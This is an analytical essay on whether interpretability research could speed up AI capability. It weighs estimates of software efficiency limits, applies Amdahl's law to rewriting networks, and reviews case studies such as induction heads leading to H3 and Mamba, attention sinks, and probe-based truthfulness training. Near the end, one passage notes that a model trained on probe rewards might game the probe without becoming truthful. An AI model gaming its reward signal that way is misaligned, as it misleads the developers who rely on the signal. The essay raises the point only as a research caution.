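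A third commenter argued that even if animal brains are also near-efficient, humans still pulled far ahead of chimpanzees. In his post, Cannell attributes the human lead mainly to language and culture, which let each generation build on the last, along with somewhat larger brains and longer childhoods. He thinks this transition can happen only once, and that AI trained on human writing has already inherited its benefits.

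In a separate exchange, a critic told Cannell that he was measuring the wrong kind of efficiency, and that what matters is how well a system does research and other difficult work for a given amount of money and compute. Planes probably use more energy than birds per kilogram carried, yet they are far more useful. Cannell answered that performance per dollar ultimately depends on the physical measures he had analysed, and that he too expected AI to outcompete people. The critic was willing to accept that the brain uses its arithmetic efficiently, but not that this leaves little room for more capability per dollar. The brain-efficiency argument cannot settle that point, because doing so would require measuring how much useful work the best possible algorithm could get from a given chip.

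### Estimates that go beyond the brain

The research group Forethought estimated in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. The group described the work as a rough research note.

Forethought's estimate is the sum of two parts. The first is the gap in learning efficiency between a future AI system and the brain. Forethought took 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning and assumed that GPT-6 would use 10^29 FLOP, supposing that compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's computations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times more compute to learn than a person does, a gap of five orders of magnitude. The second part is how far software could improve beyond the brain's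 efficiency, which Forethought put at another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The first part, the efficiency gap between current software and the brain, depends heavily on the assumed size of GPT-6, since a bigger training run makes the software look less efficient. If the largest runs are now nearer 3 × 10^27 FLOP, as growth of 5× a year suggests, the gap shrinks to about 3.5 orders of magnitude and the total to between 7.5 and 13.5.

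Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated the second part in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* by listing the ways an ideal learner could outperform a person and guessing a range for each. They thought better data alone could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient, because people have far less experience than a brain of their size could use and spend little of their time on focused study. A better learning algorithm than the brain's could add a further 3 to 30 times. They also counted gains from very capable systems learning from one another. Multiplying the low guesses gave 4 orders of magnitude and multiplying the high ones gave 12, which they cut to 10 in case some gains overlapped.

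A reader on LessWrong asked why the estimated efficiency gain from better data should stop at 300 times rather than 3,000 or 3 million, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. One of the paper's authors agreed that the figure for a better learning algorithm was "especially ungrounded" and that a much wider range would be fair. The team had interviewed people with relevant knowledge, asked them to guess, and had others review the results. The author still thought the exercise was informative, because the team might have found no large improvements but found several.

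Forethought's figure of 12 orders of magnitude for software is much less secure than its figure for computer chips in the same research note, because only the chip figure is based on a law of physics. Forethought calculates the room for better chips from Landauer's principle, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. At roughly 10 erasures per FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Today's chips manage about 10^13, so they could improve about three million times. Chip designers may never reach that limit, and computers that avoid erasing information might exceed it. For software, no known law sets a minimum for the computation needed to learn a subject such as chemistry.

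Some of the possible improvement is also beyond the reach of interpretability. Forethought counts every gain that does not come from more or better hardware, including better training data and more effective use of computation when a model answers a question. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, suggests that most measured software progress might come from better data, and that "algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name for it. Interpretability might help developers choose data, but rewriting a network's algorithms would not supply any.

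### How large a jump the gap would allow

The table converts these estimates into years of progress to show how much the disagreement matters. It assumes that the whole remaining gain arrives at once and that algorithms otherwise improve 3× a year.

| Estimate of the remaining room | Gain | Years of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Cannell's post, low | 10× | 2.1 |
| Commenter on Cannell's post, high | 1,000× | 6.3 |
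| Forethought, low | 10^9× | 19 |
| Forethought, midpoint | 10^12× | 25 |
| Forethought, high | 10^15× | 31 |

AI Impacts defines a moderate discontinuity as a jump of at least ten years of progress, and a large one as at least 100 years. By the commenter's estimate, software cannot produce even a moderate discontinuity. Forethought's estimates would allow a moderate one, but even the highest falls far short of a large one. Both estimates are approximate when expressed in years because the yearly rate of progress is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

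The effect on ability is harder to judge. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's ability by around one standard deviation, with large error bars. The estimate is based partly on programming and mathematics contests, where successive OpenAI reasoning models improved by about that much. At that rate, an increase of three orders of magnitude would be like moving from the median person to about the best in 700. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude would go far beyond any human comparison, and no one has tested whether the relationship holds that far. Redwood also mentions a higher estimate, based on the correlation between brain size and IQ, of two to six standard deviations for each tenfold increase in training compute.

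A large gap makes a jump possible but doesn't make it likely, because developers could close the gap in one step or many. A trillion-fold gain could come from one finding, from five gains as large as the one Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer, from 14 as large as the smaller estimate by Ho and colleagues, or from 105 gains of 1.3× each. Enormous improvements can be gradual. By one rough count, the cost of a transistor fell by eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, or about 1.7× a year on average.

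## What partial understanding of a model is worth

Researchers explain networks piece by piece, so the chance of a sudden jump depends partly on how useful a partial explanation is. If gains grew in proportion to understanding, AI would become more efficient gradually as the research advanced. If researchers instead had to understand nearly all of a model before they could make it much more efficient to run, years of work might bring little improvement before the last few findings brought a large one.

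### How the gain grows with the share rewritten

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, offers a simple illustration. Engineers use it to calculate how much faster a whole program becomes when they speed up only part of it:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a network's computation that someone can rewrite, and s is the factor by which rewriting reduces that computation. The rest of the network still needs as much computation as before, which limits the total gain.

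The table assumes that s is 1,000. The last column converts each speed-up into ordinary algorithmic progress at 3× a year.

| Share rewritten (p) | Speed-up | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3× | 3 months |
| 50% | 2× | 8 months |
| 90% | 9.9× | 2.1 years |
| 99% | 91× | 4.1 years |
| 99.9% | 500× | 5.7 years |
| 100% | 1,000× | 6.3 years |

Rewriting half of a network speeds it up by less than a year of algorithmic progress does, which fits the view that early understanding brings modest gains. But rewriting the last 10% makes the network another 100 times faster, so a team that did this quickly would gain more than four years of progress at once, which fits the view that capability could jump suddenly.

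Whether the speed jumps therefore depends heavily on how quickly researchers rewrite the last part of the computation. If they rewrite another 10% of the original computation every year, the network runs twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine, and in the tenth year the speed-up goes from 10× to 1,000×. If they instead rewrite half of whatever remains each year, the speed roughly doubles every year and reaches about 500× after ten years, without a sudden jump.

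By the same law, if a tenth of the computation can never shrink, the whole network cannot run more than ten times faster, however large s is. If the learned associations that Herd thought no algorithm could compress took up 30% of the computation, rewriting everything else could make the network at most 3.3 times faster, equivalent to a little over a year of progress.

The discussion so far covers only the cost of running a network. A partial finding can also help developers design or train the next one. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford's Christopher Potts lists several cases where he thinks this has already happened. Such improvements don't require understanding most of a model.

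### How much of a large model researchers understand

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve other practical goals, such as designing a better network. By this definition, understanding comes in degrees and depends on the goal. Someone may know enough to predict one kind of mistake but far too little to replace the network with code.

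In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. They trained a "replacement model" that imitates part of Haiku with 30 million features, which are units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They traced how these features influenced one another as the model responded to a prompt. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to features for Austin. When the team swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

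The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They filled the gaps between the replacement model and the original with error terms that nobody can interpret, and they took the model's attention patterns as given. They concluded that a faithful description would need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

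Understanding how the model handles a quarter of the prompts does not make p 25%. Someone who knows that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas cannot yet delete any of the network, because the same weights may be needed for other questions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that one weight can take part in many circuits, the small sub-networks that carry out particular tasks, and contribute differently to each.

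This reuse could make the gain arrive even later than Amdahl's law suggests. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each weight serves 20 unrelated behaviors, and that engineers can remove it only after explaining all 20. When they have explained 90% of the model's behaviors, they can remove 0.9^20, or 12%, of the weights, and the speed-up is 1.14×. The speed-up is 5.5× at 99% and 48× at 99.9%.

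Engineers can avoid the problem for some tasks by using ordinary code for the whole task, as chatbots already do when they run a program to add figures. The savings then grow with the share of the work that code can do. But programmers can often write such code without looking inside the network, as with modular addition.

### Networks that researchers train to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make models less tangled during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then removed everything a model did not need for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in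 ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention step carries that information to the end of the text. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list wrongly. Tests confirmed this, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

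Gao and colleagues needed roughly one researcher-day to interpret each of three circuits, even though they had chosen those three because they looked simple. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. They struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it infeasible to interpret a leading model fully in this way.

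The amount of compute these models use is evidence against the idea that a network needs less compute when people can understand it. According to one hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network by packing many concepts into the same neurons. If so, training has already compressed the computation, and untangling it makes it bigger. The s in Amdahl's formula would then be below 1. If engineers replaced a tenth of a network's computation with a version that used 100 times as much compute, the whole network would use about 11 times as much.

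The evidence is weaker against code written after studying a readable network, because a programmer who understands the quotation-mark circuit can replace it with a rule that needs almost no compute. Some of the extra compute that readable networks need also comes from training methods and chip software that Gao and colleagues think others can improve, though they doubt that these networks will ever come close to the efficiency of dense ones.

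By July 2026, researchers could explain weight-sparse models in finer detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* provides evidence that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually. The same is not true of dense models, including the ones companies sell.

### What a model loses when an explanation replaces a part

One strict test of an explanation is to replace part of a model with its explanation and measure how much worse the model becomes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this with one block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They first replaced the block with a transcoder, a wider block whose units are easier to interpret. This step alone made the model predict text only about as well as an earlier version that had seen 25% of the training data.

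Next, an AI model wrote a short explanation of each unit, and a second AI model used the explanations to predict how active each unit should be. When these predictions replaced the actual activity of all the units, the model performed about as well as a version trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the block's output to zero gave a similar result.

The explanations failed mainly because they marked too many inactive units as active. The transcoder has 32,768 units, of which only 32 are active at a time. Wrongly marking just 1% of the inactive units as active would produce about 320 false alarms, ten times the number of units that should be active. The real explanations wrongly marked about 20%. An explanation can therefore be right 99% of the time and still be nearly useless as a replacement, so even within a single block, most of the benefit may come only when the explanation is almost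 perfect.

The block also performs less than 6% of the model's multiplications, so even a replacement that required no computation would have sped the model up by at most 1.06×. The actual replacement required far more computation than the original, because a model with 8 billion weights had to make a separate prediction for each unit.

Explanations written as code have done better than explanations in prose. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads, the components that determine which other words a transformer draws on as it processes each word. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of attention patterns from four language models and had it write Python programs to reproduce them. The final library had 1,664 programs and cost about $150 to produce.

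The team then replaced heads with programs in three of the models, starting with the heads the programs matched best. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Scores on question-answering tests did not drop significantly until the team had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads.

Much of this success came from replacing heads that contribute little. Deleting up to about half of GPT-2's heads lowered its test scores barely more than replacing them with programs did. The same was true for about the first third of heads in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Programs did better than deletion once heads that mattered were being replaced, but a substantial fraction of heads still had poor matches. The results therefore overstate how much of the models' useful work the programs explain.

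Replacing a quarter of the heads would have saved little compute even if every program had been perfect. The programs replace only the step that calculates where a head attends, which accounts for at most about a sixth of the multiplications in the version of GPT-2 that the team used. If the programs took no compute to run, the model would be about 4% faster, which is roughly two weeks of algorithmic progress. The programs do take some compute, so the real speedup would be smaller. Hayes and colleagues set out to test accuracy, not speed.

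Replacing more of a model at once is harder. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, the companion to the Haiku study, describes a replacement for all the blocks that process each word separately in an 18-layer model, with attention left unchanged. According to the notes on the paper in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. That is close enough to suggest hypotheses about the original, but not close enough for a developer to want to sell the replacement in its place.

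These losses might shrink if developers trained the rest of the network to work with its new parts. Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Hayes and colleagues did this. The training would use compute, and it could change the parts that researchers had not yet explained.

### What could slow the last stretch

Under Amdahl's law, the largest gains come from the last parts that researchers rewrite, and those are likely to be the hardest. Hayes and colleagues got their best matches on simple heads, many of which attend mostly to the first word of a text. If researchers always explain the easiest parts first, the remaining share will shrink more and more slowly, and the gain will look more like the steady doubling in the earlier example than the jump in the tenth year.

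The remaining parts may also have no short explanation. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that defy simple description. Potts describes a more sceptical view, that explanations of more complex systems become too complicated for people to use. He replies that biologists are not discouraged by the complexity of living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to keep trying, but a correct explanation could still be too long to make a model run faster.

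A rewritten system might also be useful before it was complete, which would make the gain in capability more gradual. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a network, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the full model's most likely next words. If the same held for rewritten code, developers could release a system that needed little compute and handled easy predictions long before they could match the whole model. But the part that works for one output may not work for another, so the result does not show that one small program could work for every input.

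### What could speed it up

The last part of understanding a model could go quickly if one finding explained many parts of the network at once. There is some evidence that networks reuse the same mechanisms. For nearly all the attention heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best-fitting program was one Claude had written for a different head. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses some of the same features for arithmetic problems and for other text that calls for addition. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that small and large models share the same basic circuits. If so, researchers could learn these circuits in small models and then look for them in large ones.

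Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a broader kind of shared structure. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. They call the collection of patterns the J-space. Only a few dozen concepts are present in it at any moment, and they make up under 10% of the model's internal activity. But in some parts of the network, about 100 times as many components read from or write to these patterns as do so with ordinary ones.

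The model uses the same patterns for many tasks. When the researchers replaced the pattern for France with the one for China, the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. When they removed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero.

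A developer who could rewrite the J-space wouldn't save much compute, since most of the model's activity lies outside it. But Amdahl's law measures a part's importance only by the compute it uses, and the J-space seems to matter far more to reasoning than its size suggests. If better understanding let developers make the J-space hold more or work more reliably, the model might become more capable even if it used no less compute. Anthropic reports no such gain in its summary, which emphasizes detecting hidden misbehavior.

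The finding also leaves most of the model unexplained. It shows where many components exchange intermediate results, but not how each component calculates them. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes its method as approximate and incomplete. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. A principle that explained the calculations would have a much larger effect, especially if, as some people suspect, intelligence rests on one simple algorithm.

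Automation could shorten the last part of the work even if no such principle exists. Nobody knows how many separate behaviors a large model has. If it had a million, and each took a researcher one day to explain, 1,000 people would need about four years. Hayes and colleagues paid about nine cents for each program, and at that rate a million explanations would cost about $90,000. Many of their programs matched simple heads well, but the matches for much of the rest were poor, so a jump would depend on how quickly AI systems improve on the difficult parts.

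## What interpretability findings have added to model performance

For more than a decade, researchers have used interpretability findings to design or train the next network. They have published many of the results, which give some idea of how large the gains were, how long they took and whether they lasted.

### How transformers copy from earlier text

The best-known case starts with a mechanism for copying. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a story mentions "Doctor Okafor" once and the word "Doctor" appears again a page later, "Okafor" is a good guess for the next token, even if the name never appeared in the training data.

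*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how transformers make this guess. Two attention heads in different layers work in sequence. The first passes information from each token to the next, so the position of "Okafor" also records that "Doctor" came just before. When "Doctor" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, searches the earlier text for a position with that record. It finds "Okafor" and makes that token more likely.

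"In-context Learning and Induction Heads", a 2022 paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, found that induction heads form quite suddenly early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict what follows. It argued that the heads might account for most of this ability, called in-context learning. The evidence was strongest for small models, where the researchers could remove the heads and measure how much the ability declined.

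### A rival to the transformer

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the finding to improve a different kind of network, the state space model. A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. A state space model keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it at each token:

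new state = A × old state + B × token

output = C × new state + D × token

Training adjusts the matrices A, B, C and D. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But these models predicted text less well than transformers, and it was unclear whether they lacked some ability or had only been tuned less.

Fu and colleagues looked for a missing ability with two tests based on the work on induction heads. In the first, a special marker appears in a string of random tokens, and when it appears again the model must recall the token that followed it. The second, associative recall, uses pairs. After reading "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the model should answer 2. They gave both tests to networks of only two layers, including two earlier state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces:

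| Test | Random guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 (the new design) | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5.0% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25.0% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

They concluded that the older designs could not reliably remember what followed a particular event or compare tokens that are far apart. Their new layer, H3, adds both abilities. It makes three versions of each token, a query Q, a key K and a value V, and calculates

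output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. SSM_shift is a state space model that remembers only the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is one that can hold information over the whole text.

If the text contains the pair "a 3", SSM_shift still holds "a" when the layer reaches 3. Because the previous token is "a", the inner multiplication lets the 3 into long-term memory. SSM_diag then outputs the 3 at every later position, but the multiplication by Q passes it on only when the current token is "a" again. As in a transformer's two heads, one step uses the previous token and another matches the current token to an earlier one.

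### What H3 gained

Fu and colleagues then tested the design on real text, in 12-layer networks with about 125 million weights. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces, 21.0 for H3 and 20.6 for the transformer. H3 closed most of the gap between the other two designs and the transformer. A hybrid that kept attention in two of its layers beat the transformer, with 19.6.

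They also trained larger hybrids on the Pile, a public collection of text, and compared them with GPT-Neo, a family of openly available transformers. GPT-Neo's scores at three sizes show roughly how quickly perplexity falls as a transformer grows. The fourth column below uses this to estimate how much larger a GPT-Neo model would have to be to match the hybrid. The last column converts that multiple to years at 3× a year, assuming that all the models saw similar amounts of text, so that the multiple also applies to training compute.

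| Weights | GPT-Neo perplexity | Hybrid H3 perplexity | Matching GPT-Neo | Equivalent algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 9.4 | 8.8 | 1.4× larger | 4 months |
| 1.3 billion | 6.2 | 6.0 | 1.3× larger | 3 months |
| 2.7 billion | 5.7 | 5.4 | 1.6× larger | 5 months |

Rounding alone means the true multiple at 1.3 billion weights could be anywhere from about 1.15× to 1.5×. Scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, also differed only a little. With no worked examples in the prompt, the largest hybrid averaged 56.8%, GPT-Neo 54.6%, and OPT, a similar transformer from Meta, 55.5%. The largest hybrid had about 1/65 as many weights as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier.

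With 1.3 billion weights, the hybrid generated text 1.5 times as fast as a transformer after a prompt of 512 tokens, and 2.4 times as fast after 1,536. A gain of 2.4× equals almost ten months of progress at 3× a year. But that speed comes from the running summary, which state space models had before anyone described induction heads.

Comparing the H3 hybrid with Gated State Spaces separates the contribution of the induction-head work from that of the hybrid arrangement. Gated State Spaces had almost completely failed the induction test, but when it was also given two attention layers, its perplexity fell to 19.8, only 0.2 worse than the H3 hybrid. Most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer therefore did not depend on the new layer, presumably because the two attention layers could do the copying. By the conversion used in the table, the remaining 0.2 points correspond to two or three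 weeks.

Later work also casts doubt on how faithfully H3 reproduced the mechanism. In a comparison of several architectures on associative recall, H3 and its successor Hyena failed, although H3 had scored 99.8% in its first, smaller test. Transformers and a design called Based succeeded, and experiments on their internal workings showed that both use induction to store each pair. The other state space models seemed to work out the association only at the last token, in a single layer. A model whose design was inspired by a mechanism can therefore still learn something else in training.

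Trial and error could plausibly have led to H3. Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others had already used associative recall to study memory in neural networks in 2016, and Fu and colleagues modelled part of the H3 layer on linear attention, an existing substitute for standard attention that needs less computation. The work on induction heads seems mainly to have helped them know which failures to look for.

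### What became of H3's successors

Poli and colleagues (2023) developed Hyena, which replaces attention with very long filters and multiplications. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, they thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration, including Nanda and colleagues, who had explained the modular addition network. They reported that Hyena matched a transformer with 20% less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens, a gain of 1.25×, or two to three months of algorithmic progress.

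The most influential successor was Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced at the end of 2023. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap with attention in language modelling. But H3 still used the same A and B for every token. Mamba calculates them from the token itself, so it can leave its state almost unchanged when a token is unimportant.

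In *lawrencec's shortform* on the AI Alignment Forum, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan noted in 2024 that Mamba matched modern transformers in training efficiency and was much more efficient to run. On a toy induction task, it handled sequences much longer than those it was trained on. Mamba's developers cited the induction-head work among their inspirations, and Chan considered this line of research the strongest argument that interpretability has side effects on capability.

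He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, though he was not very sure. Researchers had studied networks on toy tasks long before, and Mamba's developers did not use the specific tests from Olsson and colleagues' paper.

H3's lead of three to five months was over GPT-Neo, an old baseline. By one reading of the curves in the Mamba paper, Mamba and a modern transformer recipe each needed about half as much training compute as H3 for the same result, and about a fifth as much as Hyena. That factor of two would put H3 seven or eight months behind modern transformers.

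Architectures that mix layer types have done better than those that use only one. StripedHyena combines Hyena layers with attention, and its developers reported that a network with attention in a quarter of its layers needed half as much training compute as a pure transformer. If that held for leading models, it would be worth seven or eight months of progress. A later version of StripedHyena became the basis of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA, whose sequences are extremely long.

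Some commercial language models also use mixed designs. IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, combine Mamba layers with fewer attention layers, much as the H3 hybrid did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies use anything similar. The idea that companies have visibly adopted, a fast running summary with some attention added, is the part that owes the least to the discovery of induction heads.

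### Attention with nowhere to go

The second case is a flaw researchers found in ordinary transformers. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens it can see, and the shares must add up to 100% even when the head has nothing useful to contribute, which is the case for many tokens.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) found that attention heads give much of their attention to the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are, and named these tokens attention sinks. The finding explained why models broke down in very long conversations when a program discarded the oldest text to save memory, since that text included the sinks. Keeping the first few tokens along with the recent text fixed the problem without retraining.

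Related work found that a few of the numbers inside a transformer, especially at these same tokens, can be thousands of times larger than the rest. These outliers make it hard to store a model's internal values with fewer digits, a common way to make it cheaper to run.

Qiu and colleagues (2025), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested a remedy in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input. A gate near 0 removes almost all of a head's output, so a head with nothing to add no longer needs a sink. In their tests, the first token's share of attention fell from about 47% to about 5%, and the extreme values mostly disappeared.

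The gate lowered perplexity by up to 0.2 and raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about two points. If the starting perplexity was near 6, this matches the improvement from GPT-Neo to the H3 hybrid at 1.3 billion weights, which was equivalent to about three months of progress. The conversion to months is rougher here because the Qwen models had a different architecture and training data.

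The gated attention paper came out about 20 months after Xiao and colleagues described the sinks. Four months later, in September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which uses the method. OpenAI dealt with the same problem differently in gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. Each attention head in those models has a learned value that absorbs attention the head does not need, so no real token has to serve as the sink.

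The Qwen team would very probably have found the gate without knowing about sinks. Gates had been common in neural networks since the LSTMs of the 1990s, and the team found the best position for this one by comparing about 30 variants. The research on sinks helped explain why that variant won and gave a reason to expect benefits on long texts. Such an explanation can save a developer some experiments and make an unfamiliar change seem safe enough for an expensive training run. The results don't show how much time it saved the Qwen team.

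### Looking facts up

A language model often has to recognize a fixed phrase, such as a person's full name, which may take up several tokens. Interpretability researchers have found that a model pieces together the name's meaning over several early layers. It repeats the same calculation each time the name appears.

Cheng and colleagues (2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, tried to avoid this work in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Their module, Engram, keeps a large table with an entry for short sequences of two or three tokens. The model looks up the entry for each sequence directly, and a gate controls how much of it is used. A lookup takes no more computation in a larger table. The table thus keeps facts in cheap storage, as a rewritten system could, but developers train it together with the rest of the network.

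Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-weight model using Engram with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same number of weights and used the same compute. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, as might be expected from adding a memory, but it also scored 5.0 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and 2.4 points higher on a mathematics test. After examining the trained models' internals, the researchers concluded that Engram's table had taken over routine recognition, which left more layers free for reasoning.

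Converting the gains in test scores into months of progress would require knowing how much the baseline model's scores rise with more compute. The gains were also measured on a model far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, the company's 671-billion-weight model from 2024. Still, developers would want to use a design that modestly improves reasoning at equal compute in a larger training run.

Engineers predicted text with tables of short word sequences for decades before neural networks took over the task. Interpretability findings gave Cheng and colleagues a reason to bring such a table back and to put it in the early layers.

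### Passing notes to the next token

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2025), then at Meta, proposed another small change in his series *Physics of Language Models*. Differences between architectures are hard to measure reliably in modestly sized models trained on ordinary text, so he trained networks on synthetic tasks that each isolate one ability, such as reasoning through several steps. He found that transformers use attention wastefully to move information between neighbouring tokens.

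His remedy, the Canon layer, gives each token a weighted sum of its own representation and those of the few tokens before it:

new hₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t, and the network learns the weights w. This adds very little computation. In the synthetic tasks, it roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps a network could handle. It also made up much of the difference between strong and weak architectures. Doubling the reasoning steps on an artificial task is weak evidence of how much compute would be saved on ordinary text, so this result is also hard to convert into months.

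The change resembles the first half of the induction mechanism, in which one attention head passes information to the next token. H3's shift matrix does a similar job. These designs all build in something that a transformer otherwise has to learn to do with attention.

An automated search had already found much the same thing. In *Primer*, So and colleagues (2021) at Google had a program mutate the transformer's code and keep the variants that trained best. One of the two most valuable changes in the winning design mixed each token with the two before it, inside the attention layers. They reported that the whole design, at 500 million weights, cut the compute needed to match the original by 4×, or about 15 months of progress. The search found the change by trial and error, with no understanding of why it worked, and the paper appeared in September 2021, some months before Anthropic's researchers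 published their first account of induction heads.

### Using a network's internal signals in training

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* proposes a more ambitious use of interpretability findings than changing a network's architecture. Developers now feed data to a network and retrain it if something goes wrong. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, wants to replace this with what it calls intentional design. Developers would trace a bad behavior to particular parts of the network and particular training data, edit those parts, and control what training changes.

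Most of the benefits the company describes concern reliability. A few would affect capability, including finer control over training and more efficient distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. The essay argues for what these tools could do but gives no measurements of compute saved. It also comes from a company that needs customers and investors to believe in the plan.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire's researchers trained small detectors, or probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim it had just written was false. They then used the probes as a source of reward to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. Goodfire reported that the resulting system was 58% less likely to state falsehoods than the original and did about as well on standard tests.

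The usual way to get such a reward is to have people or a second model check each claim, which costs much more than reading activity the model has already produced. The method may therefore help wherever a network holds information that developers cannot cheaply check from outside. But the reported gain is in truthfulness, on one model of moderate size, and the company measured it itself. An outside test matters more for this method than for a new architecture, because a model rewarded by a probe may learn to score well on the probe without becoming more truthful.

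It is also harder to say that trial and error would have found this method. A developer can try 30 kinds of gate without knowing what any of them does, but has to find a signal for falsehood inside the network before using it as a reward. Developers don't need to understand the network to test whether the method works better than putting the same effort into ordinary checking.

### The dispute over the record

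In 2023, a post on the AI Alignment Forum presented H3 as a real example of interpretability research advancing capability. Its author did not expect H3 or Hyena to shorten the time to advanced AI by much, but worried about the principle that people who understand systems better will also improve them.

Chan replied that the paper should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Other researchers had credited earlier interpretability work for their advances, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or held up as models grew. He connected this with Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more compute tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. He was less dismissive in his 2024 comment on Mamba, because he could see the same line of work producing a competitive model.

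Potts says it is unfair to think that interpretability has produced no major innovations. He credits induction heads for H3 and Based, and says the study of outliers and attention sinks has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", though he does not quantify them. His oldest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what each layer of an image-recognition network responds to.

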